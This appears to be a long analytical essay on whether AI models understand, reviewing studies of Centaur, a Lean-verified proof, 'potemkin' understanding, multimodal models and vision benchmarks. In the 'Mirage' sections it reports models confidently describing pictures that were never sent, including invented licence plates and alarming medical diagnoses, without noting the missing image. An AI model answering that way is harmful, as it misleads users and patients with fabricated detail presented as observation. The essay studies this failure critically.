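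Trott and colleagues noted that the result supports two opposite conclusions. One is that GPT-3 implicitly represented what Sean believed, which is how many researchers interpret success by infants and apes. The other is that the test doesn't measure the ability to represent beliefs, since a system without that ability can do well. Which conclusion seems better depends on whether someone was already more confident in the test or in their doubts about the model. But anyone who chooses the second should also become less confident about what the same test shows in children. Povinelli's critics might have raised the same point with him about chimpanzees.

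### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues draw an ambitious conclusion from a match between a model's behaviour and people's. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote the experiments as text, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, on this text to predict what each person would choose next. They present the resulting model, Centaur, as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

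They measured the fit with the usual training penalty for language models, applied to the choice each person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44 on participants whose data it hadn't seen, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

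In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring human-like cognition from this fit. They accuse Centaur's supporters of the "ascription fallacy", a term they take from Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The fallacy is to treat human-level performance as a sign of human-like mechanisms, and then explain the machine's output with the theory that explains human behaviour. They think the match is especially weak evidence in Centaur's case, because the researchers trained the model to produce it.

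Da Pelo and colleagues used the "two-step task", one of the experiments Binz and colleagues rely on most, to show that the fit doesn't need a special model of cognition. A player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure, and the aliens' generosity changes slowly during the game. Suppose a ship goes to the other ship's usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same ship again, but one who thinks about the route will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. People mix the two strategies.

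Da Pelo and colleagues took five general language models that nobody had fine-tuned on the 160 experiments, and let them look up information about the task's rewards. They then compared how well each one predicted human choices with the scores that Binz and colleagues had published:

| System | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with look-up | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 with look-up | 0.55 |
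| GPT-4o with look-up | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with look-up | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with look-up | 0.58 |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 |
| Guessing between two options | 0.69 |

Da Pelo and colleagues' five systems all did worse than Centaur, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick (p ≈ 0.095), but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good. Their claim that these systems match Centaur's performance is therefore too strong.

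The scores also aren't directly comparable, as Da Pelo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Centaur's score comes from 9,702 choices in a version of the game with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and the other five scores come from 300 choices. Centaur's probabilities came directly from the model, whereas Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the other models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times and counting the answers. They did this with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to produce the same answer every time, so it isn't clear that the counts reflect the models' probabilities.

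Performance also depended heavily on what the systems could look up. When the researchers removed the current round's reward from that information, Llama 4 Maverick's penalty rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, which is hardly better than guessing.

The argument has a further difficulty, which is that the five systems are language models, as Centaur is. Unless we already know that they lack human-like cognition, their success doesn't show that a system without it can fit the data. Da Pelo and colleagues defend this assumption with a scoring scheme that compares a system's structure with theories of how people do the task. Centaur gets 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, and 0.42 overall. The structure score is low partly because they find no explicit representation in Centaur of where each ship is likely to go. But they infer this from the type of network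 Centaur is, and researchers would have to look inside a network to find out whether it has learned such a representation.

The experiment therefore adds less to the case against Centaur than the logical point that many mechanisms could produce the same choices. A model trained to reproduce those choices might have any of those mechanisms.

Binz and colleagues can reasonably answer that they also tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data. That data included the spaceship game but not the magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the alternatives did. It also did better on a gambling game with three options, when the closest games in its training data had two, and on logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out. By the reasoning in the table of invented percentages, these are better tests than more of the same experiments, because a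 shortcut tied to one story or one type of game would probably fail them.

The researchers also checked whether Centaur fails where people fail. In one study, volunteers predicted the moves of other people or of an artificial player in simple games, and did badly with the artificial player. Centaur was right about the human players 64% of the time and about the artificial ones 35%. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have learned things that matter in human cognition. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who wasn't involved, called the model "pretty impressive".

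This result counts against the idea that Centaur is just a good all-purpose predictor. But a model trained only on what people do could easily share their weaknesses, however it works inside. Centaur also lacks some human weaknesses. Science (2025) reports that critics pointed to its superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall far more digits than a person could.

Binz and colleagues can also say that a model doesn't have to work like a mind to be useful for studying one. In a case study that relied only on Centaur predicting well, they had another AI model propose an explanation of how people chose between products, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the explanation didn't. They used these choices to find what the explanation was missing, and ended up with a simple model that people can read and that predicts as well as Centaur.

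The ascription fallacy is about whether a machine works *as we do*, not whether it understands. Da Pelo and colleagues criticise Centaur because its memory isn't limited to three or four items, which is a fair criticism of a model of the human mind. But nobody would say that a lawyer who can keep ten clauses in mind understands a lease less well than one who can keep only four. Block's Martians would fail the same test. So even if Centaur's critics are right, a model might understand something by a method that no human uses.

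### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a much harder test than leases or spaceships. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

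As with the unit distance problem, there was no existing solution to copy. Checking the argument in Lean also removes the worry, raised about the Turing test since ELIZA, that judges might be fooled. Lean will reject a confused argument even if it is fluent enough that it could persuade a tired reader.

Luck and blind search aren't serious explanations either, because there are too many possibilities, which is also why Block's machine can't exist. Even with only two plausible ways to continue after each line, a 76,000-line proof would have more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Something must have directed the search towards steps worth trying.

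We can't tell from the proof what that was. It might have been a grasp of why the hypothesis is true, or it might have been many learned hints about which techniques tend to work on which problems, combined with a checker that rejected failed attempts. Either could have produced the same 76,000 lines. Shortening the proof is some evidence of seeing which parts matter, but a program can remove repetition from a text without knowing what the text is about.

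We also have to ask which system the evidence is about. Claude worked with a mathematician and a proof checker, and the proof alone doesn't show how much each contributed. It may be more natural to credit some of the understanding to the whole group, as we do when a research team solves a problem no member could have solved alone.

On an ability-based account, I think this proof is still very strong evidence that AI models understand some advanced mathematics. A single good move may be luck, as Ryle said, but the proof took a long series of moves, and Mowshowitz describes other proofs arriving "fast and furious". On a model-based account, the proofs rule out the simplest explanations but don't settle which of the others is right, and they provide no evidence about whether the models have experiences.

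AI has also made a proof weaker evidence that its author understands it. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work.

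The committee has the same problem as people who test models. Suppose that a few years ago an author who didn't understand a subject had a 5% chance of producing a good paper on it, and one who did had a 95% chance. If the committee started from even odds that an author understood the subject, a good paper would have raised that probability to 95%. If AI increases the 5% to 60%, the same paper raises the probability only to 61%, because authors can now often use AI to produce a good paper without understanding the subject.

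A video is harder to fake than a paper, though an author could still read out an explanation a model wrote. Live questions would be a better test, because the author couldn't prepare every answer in advance. Turing recommended similar questioning for machines when he compared his test to an oral exam.

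## What it shows when a model fails to grasp its own output

Examiners who doubt that an author understands a paper can ask the author about it. Researchers have similarly had AI models produce a text, a definition or a picture and then tested them on it. Some models failed in ways that would be very odd in a person, and critics concluded that these models had not understood their own output.

### The argument from failure

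Grzankowski and colleagues introduce the reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions the tutor kept reusing. Applied to models, the argument has three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
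2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Inferring a lack of understanding from failure has a logical advantage over inferring understanding from success. If understanding always led to success, failure would rule it out, just as a dry street rules out rain if rain always wets the street. But Grzankowski and colleagues conclude only that failure should make us less confident that a model understands, because few tasks depend on a single capacity. For example, a lawyer who understands leases can still misread one in bad light.

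We can put rough numbers on this by returning to the invented example about leases. A model that understood passed 95% of the new items and a model with a shortcut passed 30%, so one failure lowered the probability of understanding from 50% to 7%. Now suppose the items arrive as blurry scans, and even a model that understands leases passes only 40% of them. If the shortcut still passes 30%, the probability after a failure is

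0.60 / (0.60 + 0.70) = 0.46

If a system that understood its own output would fail an item nearly as often as one that didn't, failing that item is almost no evidence that a model lacks understanding. To use a failure as evidence, a critic therefore needs some idea of how often a system that did understand would fail the same item.

### Questions about a model's own stories

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They predicted that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will do clearly better on tests of understanding it. They did not claim that models are always better at producing than at understanding.

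The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. The models wrote answers and, separately, picked the right answer from a list. Paid online workers also picked answers, and they judged both the models' written answers and the human-written ones that came with the tasks. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse at picking them, and on seven sets both models did. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong options were clearly off-topic. When the wrong options differed subtly from the right one, it was right 19% of the time, while people stayed accurate.

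In another test, the models wrote a text and then answered questions about it. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then had to pick the best summary of that article from several. West and colleagues kept only the texts that human judges had approved. The models still often made mistakes, and people answered questions about the same texts more accurately. GPT-4, for instance, wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

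West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people can answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly. This is plausible for short texts, but less so for a novelist's minor characters. The picture experiments have a bigger problem, because Midjourney made the pictures but other systems, including Bing Chat and Bard, answered the questions about them. A critic's mistake about a painting doesn't cast doubt on the painter's understanding of it, so these results can't show that any system failed to grasp its own output.

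### Definitions that models could not apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

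"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly while holding a wrong interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. The name refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

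Mancoridis and colleagues infer that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. That is slightly too strong, because an exam could also work on a system with very strange misunderstandings if the questions happened to expose them. But nobody wrote the bar exam to detect such misunderstandings, so their worry about exam scores is reasonable.

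To find out whether potemkins are common, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
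| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, answered that it didn't.

In reporting these results, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the figures. But the post halves the rates for all three tasks, although the researchers doubled only the classification rate, so its figure of 20% for producing and editing examples is too low.

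The post's other objection is better. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a haiku understands haikus, but students often memorise definitions they can't use. Wittgenstein similarly describes someone who thinks of the right formula but has no idea how to apply it. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the tasks. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely, but without a human score we don't know by how much.

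Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. Each model wrote an intended example or non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. The classification did not match what the model had intended to write 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering.

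This is a large improvement, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, and no model in the study got more wrong. A person who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables would also be consistent. Consistent mistakes like these suggest a wrong idea of the concept. When a model contradicts itself, that suggests it doesn't rely on any one idea of the concept.

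Another test was automated. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong. Overall, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Claude, for example, wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate of such conflicts a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But that follows only if every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept, and a model could also make a mistake by losing track of the generations.

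### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person can lose track of a long sentence without forgetting the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues report that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied this distinction to language models in 2024. A model may do worse than its competence allows because a task makes extra demands, because the model can't do enough computation before it answers, or because another process inside it interferes. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", so that neither side fails merely because the task is presented in a way that suits the other.

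The standard example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models often got wrong. A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model doesn't receive separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a perceptual one. Someone who has heard the word but never seen it written might also miscount. We can test this explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, the mistake came from how the word was split.

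De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, describe a less obvious case. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". A version of Claude that answered without reasoning initially responded that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it responded that Jake had packed the box himself and changed its answer to toys.

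This might show that the model could work out the answer but had failed to do so the first time. But its second reply began by saying that the researchers were right to question the first, so the model may have taken "Why?" as a hint that it was wrong. To rule this out, we would need to ask "Why?" after correct answers and see whether the model abandoned those too. Better evidence is that Claude scored 10 out of 10 on altered stories of this kind when it could reason before answering, compared with 7 without reasoning.

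The distinction can become an excuse, since a defender could blame any failure on some unknown obstacle. Blaming an obstacle is a good reply only if someone can identify it, remove it, and show that the model then succeeds.

### Moses and the surgeon

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early and smaller language models often made the same mistake, and use it to explain another failure that critics often cite. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man.

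In both cases a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details are checked. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason about Bible stories. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly compare some of the false statements that models make to a human memory error. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember, quite confidently, that "sleep" was on it when it wasn't.

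Models from 2025 still made mistakes of this kind. De Haan and colleagues took seven ways of altering a false-belief test and wrote new stories for each, because the original altered stories might have been in the training text. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini did well on five of the seven. GPT-5 got half marks on one of the remaining two and none on the other, and the other three models got no marks on either.

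In one of the difficult stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin then moves it onto a suitcase and leaves too. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This seems to be wrong because the flower is on the suitcase, not inside it, so Adu can see it on coming back. De Haan and colleagues think the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Another explanation is that Claude recognised the famous test and answered that instead, as models did with the surgeon.

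The parallels show only that such mistakes are compatible with understanding. We forgive people the Moses mistake because they have shown in other ways that they know the story, and because they see the mistake when someone points it out. We should forgive a model's mistakes on the same conditions. How often the mistake occurs also matters, since we would doubt that a person understood if they missed the change in every altered riddle.

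### How new, and how human?

Critics often suspect that a model passes a test because its training data contained similar questions. Changing only the names in a false-belief story makes the question new only in a trivial sense. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should say how different a question has to be to count as new, and they point out that people also depend on earlier exposure when they take tests.

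Familiarity can also cause failures. A model that has read the surgeon riddle hundreds of times may get an altered version wrong, yet solve an unfamiliar puzzle of the same difficulty. So a failure on a near copy of a famous question shows that resemblance can mislead the model, but a tester also needs unfamiliar questions to find out whether it can do the reasoning.

It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. Porada's *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025) examines tests of whether a system can tell that two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". The tests define this relation differently and don't always rank systems in the same order, so a model might lose marks on one test for following another's definition. But Porada also found that language models often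 failed when he slightly changed a test's conditions, in cases where one would expect a person to succeed.

Grzankowski and colleagues also ask how closely a capacity has to resemble its human version. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs. But if a belief is only whatever helps predict what a system will do, even a chess program may have some. Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model's method can't be general just because it differs from ours.

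This is a problem for Mancoridis and colleagues when they stress that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. Block's Martians might also make mistakes that no human would. But the reason to doubt GPT-4o's grasp of rhyme doesn't depend on a comparison with people. It described what a rhyme scheme requires, broke that requirement, and identified its own error. If a Martian did this regularly, we would doubt its grasp of rhyme too.

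### Recognising facts before producing them

The models in the two main studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. More recent work has found that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could say whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, the models forgot how to name the cure sooner than how to recognise it.

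GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For the least documented events, the models could neither produce the figure nor check it. For events with somewhat more coverage, they could check figures they couldn't produce, and for well-documented events they could do both.

People also recognise more names than they can recall, so this gap isn't evidence against understanding. Nor does it contradict West and colleagues, because GPT-4 might recognise more than it could write and still recognise less than a person who wrote equally well.

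Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, the models began to give only the new answer but accepted both when asked to check. Accepting both needn't be a mistake for the invented drug, since a disease can have two cures, but it would be a contradiction for a fact with only one right answer, such as who holds an office today. The models accepted both because the training text didn't include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. A person who hears that a new mayor has taken office usually infers that the old one has left, but the trained models apparently did not make this kind of inference.

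Some evidence also suggests that models handle their own words better than those of other models. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions about collections of scientific data. Models generally scored higher on questions they had rephrased themselves than on those another model had rephrased, perhaps because they could resolve ambiguities they had introduced. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to make sense of their own output.

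### Models that answer in words and pictures

Some newer models can both answer questions about images and create them, so they allow a fairer test than pairing Midjourney with Bard. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a persistent tendency for such models to understand images more reliably than they generate them. Developers have tried to use this difference, for example by having a model score its own pictures during training.

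Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote or adapted 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. In one type of question, a picture shows three ducks and two birds of another kind, and the model has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. The table gives the results for Bagel, an open model trained to produce both text and images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of questions Bagel would get right in both forms if success in one were independent of success in the other.

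| Type of question | Right in text | Right as an image | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Counting and swapping | 17% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Following instructions | 59% | 76% | 46% | 45% |
| Reasoning | 36% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so we can tell very little about whether Bagel could draw an answer from whether it answered correctly in words. This is surprising, because some questions are presumably easier than others in both forms, which alone should produce some overlap. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 did better than Bagel on all four types, but on world knowledge it got 96% right in text and only 68% in images.

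A failed drawing is weak evidence by itself. Many people who know who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* couldn't draw a recognisable Gabriel García Márquez. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training three models on deliberately wrong labels, such as "rice cooker" for a microwave oven. Models trained to describe pictures with the new labels mostly went on drawing as before, and models trained to draw by the new labels mostly went on describing pictures as before. Poor drawing ability can't explain this, because the models could learn to draw the swapped objects when trained to. These models seem to store what a word means in a description largely separately from what it means in a request for a picture.

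Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *Unison*, measure something similar by checking whether a model's answers about a picture agree with the picture it draws from a matching caption. A model that says there are six people in a picture of five, and then draws six, gets no marks because the agreement rests on a mistake. That makes sense for a test of quality, but a shared mistake would be better evidence than a shared success that seeing and drawing rely on the same representation. Similarly, a pupil who makes the same spelling mistake in every essay probably has one wrong idea about the word.

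Learning to create images doesn't seem to help models much with understanding them. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 systems, comparing models that do both with the vision-language models they were built from. The combined models generally did worse at understanding. Drawing a picture before answering usually made their answers worse still, often because they relied on errors in their own drawings, though drawing first did help with some spatial puzzles, visual illusions and problems with several steps. *LatentUMM* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which models that made high-quality images often failed to keep the meaning consistent when they processed those images again.

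### Which failures still count

A single wrong answer is seldom strong evidence that a model doesn't understand, because it can often be put down to an obstacle, a mistake people also make, or confusion with a familiar riddle. Failure on most questions of a kind is harder to excuse. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models and three people on visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 problems (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. Each model ran at its highest effort setting, so it's unlikely that they failed for lack of time to think, and the people's scores show that the tasks weren't confusing.

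Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of the problems, although it is among the strongest models at reasoning and programming. The results are good evidence that these models can't yet inspect a picture the way the tasks require, but they give no reason to think that the same models misunderstand a lease. The way images enter a model may partly explain the failure, just as the way text enters a model partly explained the mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". On an ability-based account, the cause hardly matters, because the models lack the ability either way.

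Contradictions are better evidence than gaps in ability of what lies behind a model's successes. If a model defines a concept correctly, repeatedly breaks its own definition and then recognises that it has done so, reliance on a single idea of the concept can't explain all three. The same is true of a model that learns a new label for describing pictures but doesn't use it when drawing. On a model-based account, these contradictions are evidence against a shared representation that guides everything the model does with the concept. An ability-based account can still credit the model with some understanding, though less, since the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested produced correct examples 60% of the time.

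Such evidence applies only to the models and concepts tested. The drop in self-contradiction from GPT-4o to o3-mini shows how quickly a result can become outdated. We also can't tell from a contradiction which process produced the correct definition. It might come from a memorised sentence, or from a representation that the model uses when it explains the concept but fails to use when it writes a poem. Further questions could make one of these explanations more likely, but researchers have to look inside the model to observe the difference directly.

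## Whether vision models use the images they describe

Before examining a vision-language model's internals, researchers can run a simpler check by removing the image and asking the same question again. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a banana and correctly answers that the banana is yellow. It may have used the photograph, or it may have relied on general knowledge that most bananas are yellow. If the only other options were "blue" and "striped", it could have inferred the answer from the options. And if the first option is usually correct in that test, a model that has learned this pattern could choose it without knowing anything about bananas.

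In *MMGist* (2026), five models from different companies received only the text of questions from well-known picture tests. They answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects.

### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested how models respond to questions about a picture when it is missing and they haven't been told so. They wrote 200 questions, such as what number is on a licence plate, with ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. They sent the questions without any pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. They counted a response as a "mirage" if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of responses were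 mirages.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Testers often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and adding this instruction raised the rate of invented details to between 90% and 100% for most models.

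The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, after falsely telling it that an image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

So a fluent description of a picture is poor evidence that a model has used the picture. But Phantom-0 doesn't show what models do when they are given one. Its questions are also all worded as if a picture were attached, and the companies' own chat apps flagged the missing picture more often than the programming interfaces the researchers used.

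### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 six established tests, with and without the images. Three were medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). For each model and test they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% correctly with them. Its mirage score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is therefore 63%. The models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80% over the six tests. The average scores for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests towards the top.

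Every mirage score was above 50%, which means that in every combination the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added. But the scores exaggerate the problem because the formula ignores lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so a model that learned nothing from the text would still get about 25%. If we subtract 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's results, the ratio falls to 22.9 / 51.0, or 45%. By this measure the images contributed more than the text did. Guessing inflates the score even more on the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD. A model that got 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%.

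A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model ignores the images it receives. GPT-5.1 answered about 1,315 MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images. Even if these included all 829 that it could answer without images, it got roughly 486 others right only when it had them. It may also have used the images for the 829, since being able to answer a question without an image doesn't mean ignoring the image when it is there.

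### What a blind score says about the test

The strongest evidence against a test came from a small language model that cannot take in images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not good evidence that a system can read an X-ray. The other models did not necessarily get their scores the same way, since the small model was trained specifically on ReXVQA questions.

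When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and better in only five, than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were there. It may also put less work into a guess, and they did not examine its internal activity to find out. In either case, testers who announce that the image is missing will underestimate how much of a test a model can answer without images.

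To repair existing tests, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. The table shows how the models did, with images, on the full tests and on the remaining questions.

| Test | Questions left | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 25% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
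| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 20% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 20% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

None of the three models had answered any of the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, but they got about 70% right when given the images. That would be very hard to explain if they ignored the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, which use microscope images, they did no better than guessing. The selection may explain part of that drop, because it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

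The method also discards many questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to ten sets of questions, using five models. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, when pure guessing would have flagged 70%, but only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which are much harder to guess.

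Ahmed and colleagues also found that images help much more on some tests than on others. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it. On MedXpertQA-MM, it rose only from 41% to 43%. In the mirage study, where GPT-5.1 could reason at length, it gained over 20 points from the images on the same test. Ahmed and colleagues cut most answers off after 128 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

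### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed and colleagues work out exactly how much next-token training penalises a model for ignoring pictures. The extra penalty for the best possible model that never uses them is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here Q is the question, V is the picture and A is the answer, and H measures how uncertain we still are about the answer. The difference is the information the picture adds about the answer once we know the question.

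Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the photographs does best by assigning those probabilities, which gives an average penalty of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. A model that identifies the colour perfectly has a penalty of 0. If the photographs show tossed coins and the question is "heads or tails?", the best average penalty without using them is 0.69. The training incentive to use the photographs is therefore about twice as strong for coins as for bananas.

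Training examples also rarely include a blank or irrelevant picture, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to one. To test this explanation, the researchers trained models further to decline to answer when shown such pictures. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered as if the picture supported the question.

| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74% | 0.4% |
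| From an unrelated field | 24% | 3.5% |
| Right kind, but the wrong picture | 38% | 24% |

The first column is evidence that the model used its pictures. The model was three times as likely to accept a blank picture as an unrelated one, but if it had ignored the pictures, it would have accepted all three kinds equally often.

The further training also made the model decline to answer for about 15% of the valid pictures, up from 3%. A version trained only on valid and blank pictures declined every blank one but still accepted wrong pictures 92% of the time, so it had learned to recognise blank pictures but not to check whether a picture fits the question.

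### Hiding part of the picture

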